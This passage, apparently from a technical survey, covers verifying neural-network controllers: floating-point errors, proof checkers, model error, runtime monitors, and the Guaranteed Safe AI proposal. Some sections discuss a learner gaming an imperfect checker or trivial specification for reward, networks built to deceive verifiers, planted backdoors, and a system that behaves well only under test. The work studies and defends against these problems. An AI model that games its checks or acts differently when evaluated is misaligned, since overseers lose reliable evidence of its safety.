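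Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that these differences can invalidate a verifier's claims. They trained two image classifiers and chose 32 test images for each. They then adjusted the brightness of every image until a complete verifier could only just certify that no small change would alter the classification. They searched for such a change to each adjusted image on five implementations of the network and found one in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of these, out of 64 tries, and the other four accounted for 8 to 18 each.

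An incomplete verifier did better on these images. It proved the property for 29 of the 32 original images of digits, but for none of the adjusted ones. Its looser bounds made it reject borderline cases, including those where rounding could change the result. This protection isn't reliable, because Jia and Rinard could also construct networks for which the incomplete verifier gave false proofs.

In the 2025 competition, the organisers noticed that a counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the results twice, first exactly and then with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of incorrect results (including missing counterexamples) rose from 62 to 495, most of them from a single tool. The entire increase came from claimed proofs that a counterexample refuted only within the tolerance.

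Those proofs may have been correct. Ladner and colleagues point out that a property can hold exactly and still fail once the judges allow some tolerance in its constraints, so a proof and a counterexample might both be correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that needs the tolerance still earns points but no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof. The organisers admit that the answer in the closest cases still depends on the implementation.

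Certificates can also have margins this small. The spacecraft's certificate $V$ must fall by at least $10^{-7}$ at each step, which is less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1. If rounding changed the policy's action enough to raise $V$ at the next state by more than the guaranteed fall, the proof would no longer cover the real run. The developer could require a larger fall, but would need a bound on the rounding error to know how much larger.

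### The network in the proof and the network in use

Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding errors and correctly bound what a network would compute with exact numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity prove that these bounds may not hold for the network in use, because its computations are rounded too. They modified a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the precision or the order of its sums. It classified 98 percent of the test images correctly on some machines and 0.1 percent on others.

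The researchers gave five such networks to eight verifiers in ten set-ups. Two of the networks were precision-dependent, and each set-up was tested on one of those two. All ten set-ups detected the problem in the easiest network, and four detected it in a harder one. None detected it in the hardest network or in the precision-dependent one. The hardest network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. They still count the missed detections as failures, because a developer can rarely list every order in which a machine might add numbers.

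These networks were designed to deceive, and rounding changes an ordinary network much less. Still, exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve the problem. Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier that solves it, but they expect one to be feasible if the deployed system always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the same order and precision. Another option is to restrict the network to coarse, evenly spaced numbers. Jia and Rinard explain that if the spacing is large enough compared with the possible error, rounding to the nearest permitted value removes the error.

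### A small program that checks proofs

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, consider it close to infeasible to verify a mature verifier directly, since it is a large program full of optimisations. The alternative is to leave the verifier untrusted and make it produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. In Marabou, this works as follows:

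1. The solver splits the problem into cases by fixing which ReLU neurons have a positive input, until only linear equations and bounds remain.
2. For a case without a solution, a theorem called the Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives one equation that the bounds make impossible.
3. The solver records the tree of cases and the multipliers for each.
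4. The checker confirms that the cases leave nothing out and repeats the arithmetic.

Desmartin and colleagues give an example of a tiny network with the output $y = 2b - a$, where $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of two neurons. For the permitted inputs, $a$ is at least 0 and $b$ is at most 1. The multiplier 1 for the equation $2b - a - y = 0$ is enough to show that $y$ can't reach 4. If $y \ge 4$, the left side is at most $2 - 0 - 4 = -2$, so it can't be 0. The solver may have to search for a long time to find the multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply and add.

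A bug in the solver can then produce an incorrect proof, but a correct checker will reject it. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), which introduced these proofs, reports that some of them were incorrect, although the verdicts they were meant to support were right.

The checker still has to be trusted. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and computes with rounded numbers. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that its core applies the Farkas lemma correctly. They haven't yet certified the whole program, which would include proving that it handles the case splits correctly, but they have proved several of the necessary properties.

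Proofs can take up a lot of memory. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that their size depends heavily on the number of splits. An algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary steps and makes proofs about ten times smaller. Exact arithmetic increases the resources needed, and Desmartin and colleagues report that their checker is more reliable but less scalable.

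Marabou can produce proofs only for networks made of linear pieces, not for the smooth networks that Vertovec and colleagues certified. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), proof production works with only some of the verifier's features. In the 2022 version, proofs did not cover the preprocessing of the formula, so checking the proof would not reveal an error there. Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, but the 2026 rules still require evidence only from tools that claim a violation.

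### When the verdict is the reward

A developer could also use the checker's verdict as the reward, giving the learner 1 whenever the checker accepts its certificate. Rare errors in the checker then matter much more. Suppose a learner proposes certificates at random. One in a thousand is valid, and one in a million is false but accepted anyway. About one in a thousand accepted certificates is then false. On a harder task, where only one proposal in a million is valid, half of the accepted certificates are false. If the policy is unsafe, no valid certificate exists, so every accepted certificate is false.

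Reinforcement learning makes false acceptances a bigger problem than random search does, because once the checker accepts a false certificate and the learner is rewarded, training makes similar proposals more likely. A loop that doesn't train on the checker's verdict still has a milder form of the problem if it keeps trying until the checker accepts. If each independent try has a one-in-a-million chance of a false acceptance, a million tries have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one.

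A perfectly sound checker doesn't help if the specification is too easy to satisfy. It would accept the trivial barrier function that is −1 everywhere, and the learner would collect the full reward. Similarly, if the specification for a sorting program only requires it to output a list in ascending order, a program that always outputs an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. For certificates, the equivalent is a fixed set of starting states that the certificate must cover, as in Mandal and colleagues' work. The learner must not be able to change this set, because the easiest one to cover is the empty set.

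Zhou and colleagues' classifiers show that ordinary training can defeat an imperfect checker. The training objective rewarded wrong answers at planted points and right answers at every other point that a search method found. All 260 planted points became real counterexamples, and 206 of them also escaped a much more thorough search after training. A checker that accepts whenever its search finds nothing, like the worst-case search that Luo and Ma use in place of a proof, would have passed those cases. The networks of Szász and colleagues show that verifiers with a soundness proof can miss failures too. In both studies the researchers built the failures on purpose, so the results show that such cases exist, but not how often a learner rewarded only by the checker's verdict would find them.

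Proof checking is the best available answer to this problem. If the learner has to supply a proof, it gains nothing from the solver's bugs, even if it controls the entire solver. A false proof would have to get past the checker's kernel, a central program small enough for researchers to verify. A second kernel adds protection if it shares no code with the first, unlike the two verifiers that relied on the same faulty library. The developer could also keep one checker out of training and use it only for the final decision.

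Even if the kernel is correct, the learner can still exploit the formula, including any mistakes made in translating the system into it. For example, any correct kernel would accept a valid proof that the vehicle never enters a state with $d < -1$, even though that is the wrong statement to prove.

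## What the world model must get right

A correct kernel can confirm that a certificate's conditions hold for the equations in the formula, but no computation on the formula can show whether the real system follows those equations.

The safety proof can tolerate some errors in the model. Let $P_s$ be the model's distribution over next states when the system is in state $s$ and follows the policy, and let $Q_s$ be the real distribution. The checker establishes that $P_s$ satisfies the certificate's conditions, and the real system is safe if $Q_s$ also satisfies them at every state of the invariant $I$. For the vehicle that always brakes, the model may be wrong about acceleration, which the policy never uses, but it must not overstate how well the brakes work.

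### How much error the decrease survives

A common measure of the distance between $P_s$ and $Q_s$ is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If it equals $\delta$, we can draw one next state from each distribution in such a way that the two draws are identical with probability $1-\delta$. Identical states have the same $W$. In the remaining cases the two values differ by at most $R$, the range of $W$ on the invariant. So

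$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{Q_s}[W(S_1)] - \mathbb{E}_{P_s}[W(S_1)]\,\right| \le \delta R.$$

If $W$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ in the model, it falls by at least $\varepsilon - \delta R$ in reality, which is positive when $\delta < \varepsilon/R$.

In Abate and colleagues' example, a number halves at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the certificate built from the value function ranges from 0 to 6.79 and falls by at least $\gamma^6$, or about 0.94, at each step. The decrease therefore holds for any $\delta$ below about 0.14, so the model could be wrong about nearly one outcome in seven.

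Most certificates will tolerate much less. The theorem behind this one guarantees only a decrease of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{\bar H-1}$, where $\bar H$ bounds the expected number of steps to the goal, and the range can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. A developer who knows nothing more can rely only on

$$\delta < (1-\gamma)^2\,\gamma^{\bar H-1}.$$

For $\bar H = 7$ this is about 0.00009, and for $\bar H = 500$ it is less than one in a million.

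States in neither set of the Streett pair can be even more sensitive to model error. There, the certificate's expected value only has to not increase, and under the second reward design it stays exactly the same. This leaves no slack, so an arbitrarily small error in the wrong direction breaks the condition.

However, total variation can be large even when the model's error is harmless. Suppose the real system multiplies the number by 0.51 instead of 0.5. From 100, the model predicts a value within 0.1 of 50, and the real value is within 0.1 of 51. These ranges don't overlap, so the total variation is 1, the largest possible. But 50 and 51 are both six steps from the goal and have the same $W$, so $W$ decreases from its value at 100 by exactly as much as the model predicted. A developer who knows what kind of error to expect does better to check the conditions for that kind of error directly.

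### The invariant has no margin

The tolerance of 0.14 applies only if the real system stays in the invariant. If the probability of leaving is 0 in the model, the real probability can still be as high as $\delta$ at each step, and any positive probability invalidates an almost-sure proof.

Suppose a gust lowers the halving number by an extra 5 in one step out of a thousand. The total variation between the model and the real system is then 0.001, less than a hundredth of the tolerance. A gust does no harm while the number is large, but once the number has settled near 0, the next gust takes it below −1, which the specification forbids. The real system therefore fails with probability one, after about a thousand steps on average.

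Over $T$ steps, the probability of leaving the invariant is at most $T\delta$. To keep it below 1 percent for 10,000 steps, a developer needs a $\delta$ of one in a million. A quantitative certificate loses strength at the same rate. Let $V$ be a supermartingale with values between 0 and 1 that bounds the probability of failure. In reality its expected value may rise by up to $\delta$ per step, so the probability of failure within $T$ steps is at most

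$$V(s_0) + T\delta.$$

For the vehicle whose brakes fail in 1 percent of steps, the certificate gave a bound of 3 percent from (3,3). If the real failure rate is 2 percent, $\delta$ is 0.01. The vehicle stops or crashes within three steps from (3,3), so the corrected bound is 6 percent, and the true probability is 5.9 percent.

An invariant depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. The halving example assumes that the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, but its invariant holds for any noise within these limits. To protect an invariant, a modeller should therefore include everything that might happen, however unlikely, but need not estimate how often it happens. Mallik and Žikelić give similar advice for safety with probability one. Their probabilistic barrier functions contain the term $1/(1-p)$, which is undefined for $p = 1$, so they recommend using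 an ordinary barrier function to prove that no possible outcome is unsafe.

Fewer states are provably safe when the model allows more outcomes. Suppose a moving vehicle may slip up to one unit further than intended whenever it brakes. From speed $v$, it may now need $v(v+1)/2$ units to stop instead of $v(v-1)/2$. The function $h = d - v(v+1)/2$ is a barrier function because one step of braking leaves $h$ unchanged if the vehicle slips by a full unit and raises $h$ otherwise. It proves 34 of the 44 non-crash states safe, compared with 40 for the vehicle that never slips. The proof doesn't depend on how often the vehicle slips or whether slips come in clusters, but it doesn't cover a slip of two units.

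### Certificates for a family of models

Sometimes a developer knows the form of the dynamics but not every number in them. For example, the vehicle's brakes might fail in 0 to 2 percent of steps. An interval model allows the failure rate to take any value in this range and to change from step to step. The certificate's condition must then hold for the worst rate. With $V = v/50$ on the 40 recoverable states and 1 elsewhere, the expected next value depends linearly on the rate, so only the two endpoints need checking. The condition holds at both, so the vehicle crashes with probability at most 6 percent from any recoverable state.

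A parametric model assumes instead that the rate is unknown but constant. Mallik and Žikelić extend supermartingale certificates to such models by adding the unknown number $u$ to the state. It never changes during a run, so the result is an ordinary MDP with one more variable, and any certificate for ordinary MDPs can be applied to it. The certificate is now a function of both the state and $u$. For the brakes, $V = uv$ works, since the expected next value is at most

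$$(1-u)\,u(v-1) + u = uv - u^2(v-1),$$

which is never more than $uv$. This one certificate gives a separate bound for every failure rate: at top speed, 3 percent for $u = 0.01$ and 0.3 percent for $u = 0.001$.

These sharper bounds are no longer guaranteed if the brakes wear out during a run. If the rate rises from 1 to 2 percent, $uv$ doubles without any change in position or speed, which the proof doesn't allow for. The interval certificate covers this case because it doesn't use the current rate.

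Mallik and Žikelić's definition also lets the strategy depend on the parameter $u$, since it requires only that each value of $u$ has a strategy that works. A robot that doesn't know its own failure rate, for example, can't follow a strategy that depends on it. A fixed policy doesn't have this problem because it chooses its actions from the state alone.

Their algorithm searches for polynomial certificates. It needs polynomial dynamics and the first few moments of every random disturbance. They tested it on a random walk along a line, where the goal is to reach a region far to the right with probability at least 0.9. The algorithm classifies parameter values by whether any strategy can achieve this, leaving part of the range undecided. With one of two solvers, it classified at least 80 percent of the range in about two minutes or less on all three versions of the walk. When the target was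 raised to 87.5 percent, one version exceeded the 15-minute limit. A robot with several joints and several unknown masses is a far larger problem than these.

One of the printed examples also fails its own conditions. It is meant to show that, for certain parameter values, the walk has at least a 10 percent chance of staying out of the target region under any strategy. But with the largest permitted action, the walk drifts to the right at all of these values, by up to 0.225 per step. The certificate increases to the right, so it rises on average where the conditions forbid it. The error may be only in the printed numbers. Anyone can find it with a one-line calculation, and being this easy to check is an advantage of certificates.

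### Models learned from data

When nobody can write down the dynamics, a program can estimate them from recorded transitions, and a statistical error bound gives the $\delta$ that the derivation above requires. With at least about $1.84/\delta^2$ independent trials, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95 percent confidence that an event's true probability is within $\delta$ of its observed frequency. If the event never occurs in $n$ trials, the $3/n$ rule gives a tighter bound.

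| Largest acceptable error $\delta$ | Trials needed for any event | Trials needed if the event never occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 95 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 18,400 | 300 |
| 0.0001 | 184 million | 30,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1.84 trillion | 3 million |

These numbers apply to one event in one state under one action. The decrease in the halving example needs only the first row's accuracy, but an invariant meant to last 10,000 steps needs the last row's accuracy in every state. In a continuous space the program never visits the same state twice, so it has to rely on nearby states behaving similarly.

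The certificate proves that the policy is safe if the true dynamics are within the error bound, and the data show with 95 percent confidence that they are. Checking the certificate further can't raise that confidence.

Researchers have used such bounds to decide when a new policy may replace an old one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes safe policy improvement, which considers every model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it improves on the old one under all of them. According to Delgrange, the method needs a lot of data and doesn't scale beyond small, discrete problems. It also guarantees only that the new policy is no worse than the old one, so the old one must already be safe.

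Training makes the data problem harder because it changes where the system goes. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot has learned its model mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. It then finds a shortcut that seems to offer a high reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has hardly been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange observes that current estimates of model error often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment, and neither assumption holds for this robot. He proposes updating the estimates as the robot learns and marking poorly explored routes as uncertified. His paper is a research agenda without experiments.

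### Models learned from images

A robot with a camera receives thousands of pixel values at each step, too many for the checkers described earlier. A latent model compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that list changes. A checker could then work on the latent state, provided the compression keeps everything that matters for safety.

Suppose the vehicle's camera shows the distance to the wall, but a single image doesn't show the speed. The states (2,1) and (2,3) then look identical and get the same latent state, although the vehicle can still stop from (2,1) and cannot avoid crashing from (2,3). No function of the latent state can distinguish them, so any certificate computed from it must either label both unsafe or wrongly label (2,3) safe. Compressing two successive images into the latent state would solve this problem, because together they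 show how far the vehicle has moved.

In general, a proof about the latent state applies to the real state only if two conditions hold. First, every unsafe real state must correspond to a latent state that is unsafe under the specification. Second, for all real states that share a latent state, the latent model must predict the next latent state within the tolerated error. Delgrange reports that researchers have adapted bisimulation metrics, which bound differences in transition probabilities and rewards, to learned latent states, and that the adapted metrics allow approximate verification of neural policies. But the error bound must hold for every image the camera might produce, including those in unfamiliar lighting, and the average error over the training images can't establish that.

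### Why a black box allows only statistical claims

No method can prove a policy safe while the dynamics are a complete black box, as Tan and colleagues concede, because any finite set of observations fits more than one environment. For example, a policy that never crashes in one environment will run for a million steps without a failure. If a second environment is identical except that each step has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a crash, the policy will still have a 99.9 percent chance of running for a million steps without a failure. Observing such a run therefore can't prove that the policy never crashes.

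Even if the developer knows that the environment is deterministic, a crash may follow from a state that the policy hasn't visited yet. To rule out the second environment, the developer needs an assumption that doesn't come from the data. If the developer also knows that moving the state by a distance $r$ changes the next state by at most $Lr$, then each observation limits what can happen at nearby states. A sufficiently dense grid of observations, together with a certificate with some margin, then proves safety for the whole region. The number of observations grows with the dimension just as it did for checking on a grid, but each grid point now requires an experiment on the real system, even at points close to unsafe states.

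Tan and colleagues suggest future work on such intermediate cases, which they call grey-box models. One of their examples is a known model with unknown parameters, the case that Mallik and Žikelić's certificates address. The proof then depends on the model's assumed form, which engineers can justify from physics or from how they built the machine.

### Checking the model while the system runs

No test before deployment can settle whether the model fits, so many researchers also check it during use. ModelPlex, developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, turns a verified model into a monitor that compares the state before and after each step and checks whether the model allows that transition. As long as every transition passes, the real run is also a possible run of the model, so the safety proof applies to it. If a transition fails, the system switches to a fallback controller.

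The alarm may come too late. Suppose the brakes always work in the model, but the real brakes fail once. If they fail at (10,3), the vehicle reaches (7,3) instead of the predicted (8,2) and can still stop. If they fail at (3,3), it reaches (0,3), where a crash is certain. The alarm is useful only if the vehicle is still in a recoverable state after one unexpected step. This is true for 34 of the 40 recoverable states, the same 34 that were safe for the slipping vehicle. The certificate therefore needs some margin for errors that the monitor hasn't detected yet.

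Testing single transitions works poorly when the model is random. If the brakes fail in 1 percent of the model's steps, a single observed failure is consistent with the model, and only a series of failures suggests that the rate is wrong. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor for this case. The certificate is a supermartingale $B$ that bounds the probability of leaving the safe set. The monitor tests whether $B$ really doesn't rise on average, using only the values of $B$ along the observed run and no model.

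It works like a gambler who bets that $B$ will rise. The gambler starts with a capital of $M_0 = 1$ and chooses a stake $\lambda_t \ge 0$ before each step. The capital then becomes

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\bigl(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(S_{t+1}) - B(S_t)]\bigr).$$

The stake is at most $1/B(S_t)$, so the capital can't become negative. If $B$ doesn't rise on average, neither does the capital, whatever the stakes. By the argument that bounds the probability of leaving a region, the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ during the run is then at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ set to 5 percent, the monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20. The bound holds however long the run lasts, but it applies to each run separately, so some false alarms are likely if a robot makes a thousand runs a day.

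The stakes affect how quickly the monitor detects a bad certificate. If the stake is always $1/B(S_t)$, the capital equals the current value of $B$ divided by its starting value. If $B$ starts at 0.1, the capital reaches 20 only when $B$ reaches 2, twice the minimum value for unsafe states. Cao and colleagues' monitor instead adapts its stakes, betting more when $B$ has recently been rising consistently and nothing when it has been falling.

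They tested both kinds of betting on simulated systems with 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs from each. For two valid certificates, the alarm rate stayed below 5 percent from every starting state. They then tested two invalid certificates. One became invalid when they changed the dynamics at step 100, and the other had errors from training. With adaptive stakes, the alarm rate exceeded 5 percent from about 80 percent of the starting states in both cases. With the fixed rule, it exceeded 5 percent from 18 percent of the starting states in one case and 24 percent in the other.

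A monitor with an alarm rate above 5 percent still misses many cases. In a setting that demands more evidence early in a run, the adaptive monitor raised an alarm in only about 47 percent of runs for each invalid certificate. An alarm also doesn't mean that the system is in danger. In the system whose dynamics changed, the certificate became invalid, but none of the million runs left the safe set. Cao and colleagues say that they test the certificate and don't predict failures.

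### Stopping a robot arm

They also tried the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a large pretrained network that acts on camera images and verbal instructions. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a bottle on a rack, and it counted as unsafe if it moved outside a box-shaped region around the workspace. The researchers introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force, and tested each in 30 runs. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints.

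The monitor's threshold can vary over a run. A low threshold early on catches faults sooner but raises the bound on false alarms, from 10 to about 27 percent with the paper's settings.

| Monitor | Bound on false alarms | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.1% |
| High threshold early on | 10% | 36.1% |
| Constant threshold | 10% | 22.2% |
| Low threshold early on | 27% | 10.6% |

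With the low early threshold, 19 of the 180 faulty runs still left the workspace, compared with 83 without the monitor. Many of the missed cases happened within 35 to 39 steps, too fast for the evidence to accumulate. None of the fault-free runs raised an alarm. Stopping the arm did not improve task completion, which was 5.6 percent in the faulty runs, compared with 6.7 percent without the monitor. Correcting the policy's actions with data from the monitored runs raised completion to 56 percent and lowered unsafe runs to 0.6 percent.

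This kind of monitor can only detect errors that show up repeatedly before the accident. It can't warn of the gust that hits the halving number in one step out of a thousand. The observed run matches the certificate's predictions exactly until the first gust, and the first gust after the number has settled is itself the failure.

### Shields and the need for a fallback

A shield, such as the filters Tan and colleagues built from learned value functions, replaces unsafe actions before the system carries them out. When a shield relies on a valid certificate, the policy needs no safety proof of its own, and the developer can retrain it at any time. The world model also has to cover less. To shield the vehicle, the model must predict its braking distance, but not where it is going or why.

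It still needs that part of the model to be right. Cao and colleagues note that two well-known shielding methods assume a known model of the system. A newer method refines its shield during use, but needs equations from an expert and a verified fallback controller. Delgrange similarly complains that shields and learned certificates in general require an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, require fully known and differentiable dynamics, or don't scale to large problems. A filter based on a learned value function runs without an explicit model, but a developer still needs one to prove that the filter is safe.

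Shields and monitors both need a safe fallback for when the normal action is unacceptable. A shield can always find one if the system starts in the certificate's safe set and the model is correct. A monitor's task is harder because it switches to the fallback when evidence suggests that the model is wrong, so the argument that the fallback is safe must not depend on the part of the model that has failed.

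The robot arm's fallback was to lock its joints, which works because an arm that doesn't move can't leave its workspace. This relies on little besides the joint brakes. The vehicle can park only if it is still far enough from the wall and its brakes still work. A walking robot falls over if its motors lock mid-step, and an aeroplane can't stop in the air. For such machines, the fallback is a controller that has to keep the system stable, and proving that controller safe requires its own model.

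### Acting on a measured state

The proofs so far assume that the policy, the shield and the monitor receive the true state. In practice they receive measurements. Suppose the true state is (2,2) but the vehicle's sensor reports (3,2). Holding speed from (3,2) would lead to (1,2), which is recoverable, so the shield allows it. The vehicle actually moves to (0,2), and a crash is certain.

If the developer knows the largest possible error, the shield can allow for it. In this case, it would permit an action only if $h$ is at least 1 at the predicted next state. In general, if the prediction may be off by up to $\eta$ and $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, the shield must require a margin of $L\eta$. Errors in speed matter more for the vehicle than errors in distance, because misjudging a speed of 3 as 2 changes $h$ by 2. Checking a fixed policy also becomes harder,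 because at every true state the checker must consider the actions the policy might take for every possible reading.

Measurement noise also undermines the betting monitor's guarantee. Suppose the certificate is valid and the noise is independent from step to step. After a reading of $B$ that happens to be too low, the next reading will on average be higher, even if the true $B$ doesn't rise. The measured values therefore violate the condition the monitor tests, and the probability of a false alarm may exceed $\alpha$. Cao and colleagues leave systems with partly hidden states to future work.

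## Whether such certificates could cover general-purpose AI

The certificates so far cover systems with a few state variables and an unsafe set that can be defined in one line. Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems in general, including systems more capable than people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan for getting them. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Alessandro Abate. Abate later co-wrote the theorems on value functions as supermartingale certificates.

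### A model, a specification and a verifier

Under their definition, a guaranteed safe system has three components. The safety specification states which effects on the world are acceptable, and ideally the public decides this through collective deliberation. The world model describes every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification. Where possible, for caution, it should allow for more than can really happen. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. This guarantee can be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges as the verifier gets more computing time.

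The model is necessary because harm depends on outcomes. Without a model, a verifier can only establish how a system's outputs depend on its inputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
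| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated search for failures, using the system's internal states | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider a verifier strong enough only if it is at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can calculate how much of the state space it has not yet covered, and a level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero.

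A value function that passes a sound check reaches level 9, and the braking-distance proof is short enough for level 10. Luo and Ma's search for the worst violation is closer to level 5. The specifications in these experiments are at level 3, since "never enter these states" is a hand-written rule for a limited property. The world models are harder to place, because Dalrymple and colleagues say that engineers who write a model by hand could reach level 4 or 5 but define level 4 as requiring a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. A spacecraft model that experts have audited but not proved sound is at level 3.

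Reward design supplies only the candidate certificate for the verifier to check.

### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can find failures but can't rule them out. They point out that developers evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without the trigger. Even after an honest test, conditions can change. For instance, people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. A sufficiently capable system might also recognise features of the test environment and behave well only there.

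One of their examples overstates what testing can show. They write that after a million miles without an intervention, a car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the $3/n$ rule, the 95 percent upper bound is three failures per million miles. A car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 percent chance of passing this test.

They also draw an analogy with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. This is good evidence for using theory, but weaker evidence for proofs. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson notes that structural engineers' models estimate how likely a bridge is to fail, and nobody treats those estimates as guarantees.

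### Five premises

The case for guaranteed safe AI can be laid out as five premises:

1. People can specify harm formally.
2. Someone can build a good enough model of the part of the world that the system affects.
3. Developers can find a policy with a certificate relative to that model.
4. Checking the certificate is affordable.
5. The system carries out only certified actions.

A system is safe in practice only if all five premises hold. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's authors, calls Dickson's essay and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* the two most substantive critiques. Both mainly dispute the second premise.

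### Specifying harm

Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of the difficulty with the first premise. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but beliefs are difficult to extract from a black box. A simpler substitute for harm, such as a list of forbidden topics, may work until a capable system optimises against it. Dickson adds an example from misinformation, where a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, so the photograph alone doesn't determine whether sharing it is acceptable.

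One reply is to define harm through causation. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann describes specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the system had done nothing. This helps decide which harms to attribute to the system, but someone still has to say which outcomes are harmful.

A more practical reply is to specify the whole system instead of its parts. A rule that the car must not hit anyone can refer to positions and speeds, even though nobody can write a formula for which images contain a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues also list properties narrow enough to state today. For example, a proof could show that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens.

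Dickson argues against the DNA example that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. A commenter on his essay objected that the proposal was only to check narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make particular pathogens. The paper contains both versions. The narrower one concerns a DNA synthesiser, and the broader one a "bioengineering agent" that verifies, for any given sequence, whether the risk of harmful applications stays below a bound. Dickson's objection is strong against the broader version but has little force against the narrower one. However, the narrower version offers no protection against a dangerous sequence that is not on its list of pathogens.

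Dalrymple and colleagues argue that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, so the problem isn't unique to theirs. This is only partly convincing, because a human tester can recognise a harm that nobody defined in advance, whereas a verifier will approve anything the specification doesn't exclude. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help, for example by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict, so that people can decide which they prefer.

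### Modelling organisms and people

Dickson supports his objection to the second premise with examples of what scientists can currently model. In 2022, researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes of a single cell's activity, and they chose a minimal cell because a human one would have been too complex. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. A simulation also requires data on the starting state. Scientists at Google needed several years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds says the biological proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

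Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model doesn't have to be complete and can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ in each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model remains safe for $n$ steps with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

Reporting a guarantee this way is honest, but the guarantee may be weak. For a system that acts once per second with $\epsilon$ at one in a million, the formula gives about 92 percent for a day. For a year, it gives a number too close to zero to be useful. The system might still be safe for that long, since not every model error causes harm, but the proof no longer shows it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues.

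For human behaviour, they propose listing what people might do, without estimating how likely each action is, and requiring safety in every case. Suppose the wall in the braking example is a person who may walk up to one unit towards the vehicle in each step. If every contact counts as a crash, no state is safe, because the person can walk into a parked vehicle. The designer could assume that people never do this, but then the proof wouldn't cover anyone who does. Alternatively, the designer could count contact as a crash only while the vehicle is moving. A vehicle at speed $v \ge 1$ must then be at least $(v-1)(v+2)/2$ units from the person to be safe, and 37 of the 44 original non-crash states are provably safe.

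It is much harder to see how this would work for a system that talks to people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says the approach addresses systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. A reader commenting on the piece asks how anyone would construct a cautious model of human psychology, or a specification that rules out exploiting it. If the model allows any reaction to any message, every message might lead to harm, and the only safe action is to stay silent. If it allows fewer reactions, somebody has to justify leaving the others out.

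Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that good enough models are possible, because the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, and it can do that only if it predicts the world accurately. But a planner needs just one plan that works and can avoid situations it can't predict, while a safety proof has to cover every situation the system might enter. The planner's model may also be a network that no human can audit, which wouldn't give the verifier a trustworthy model.

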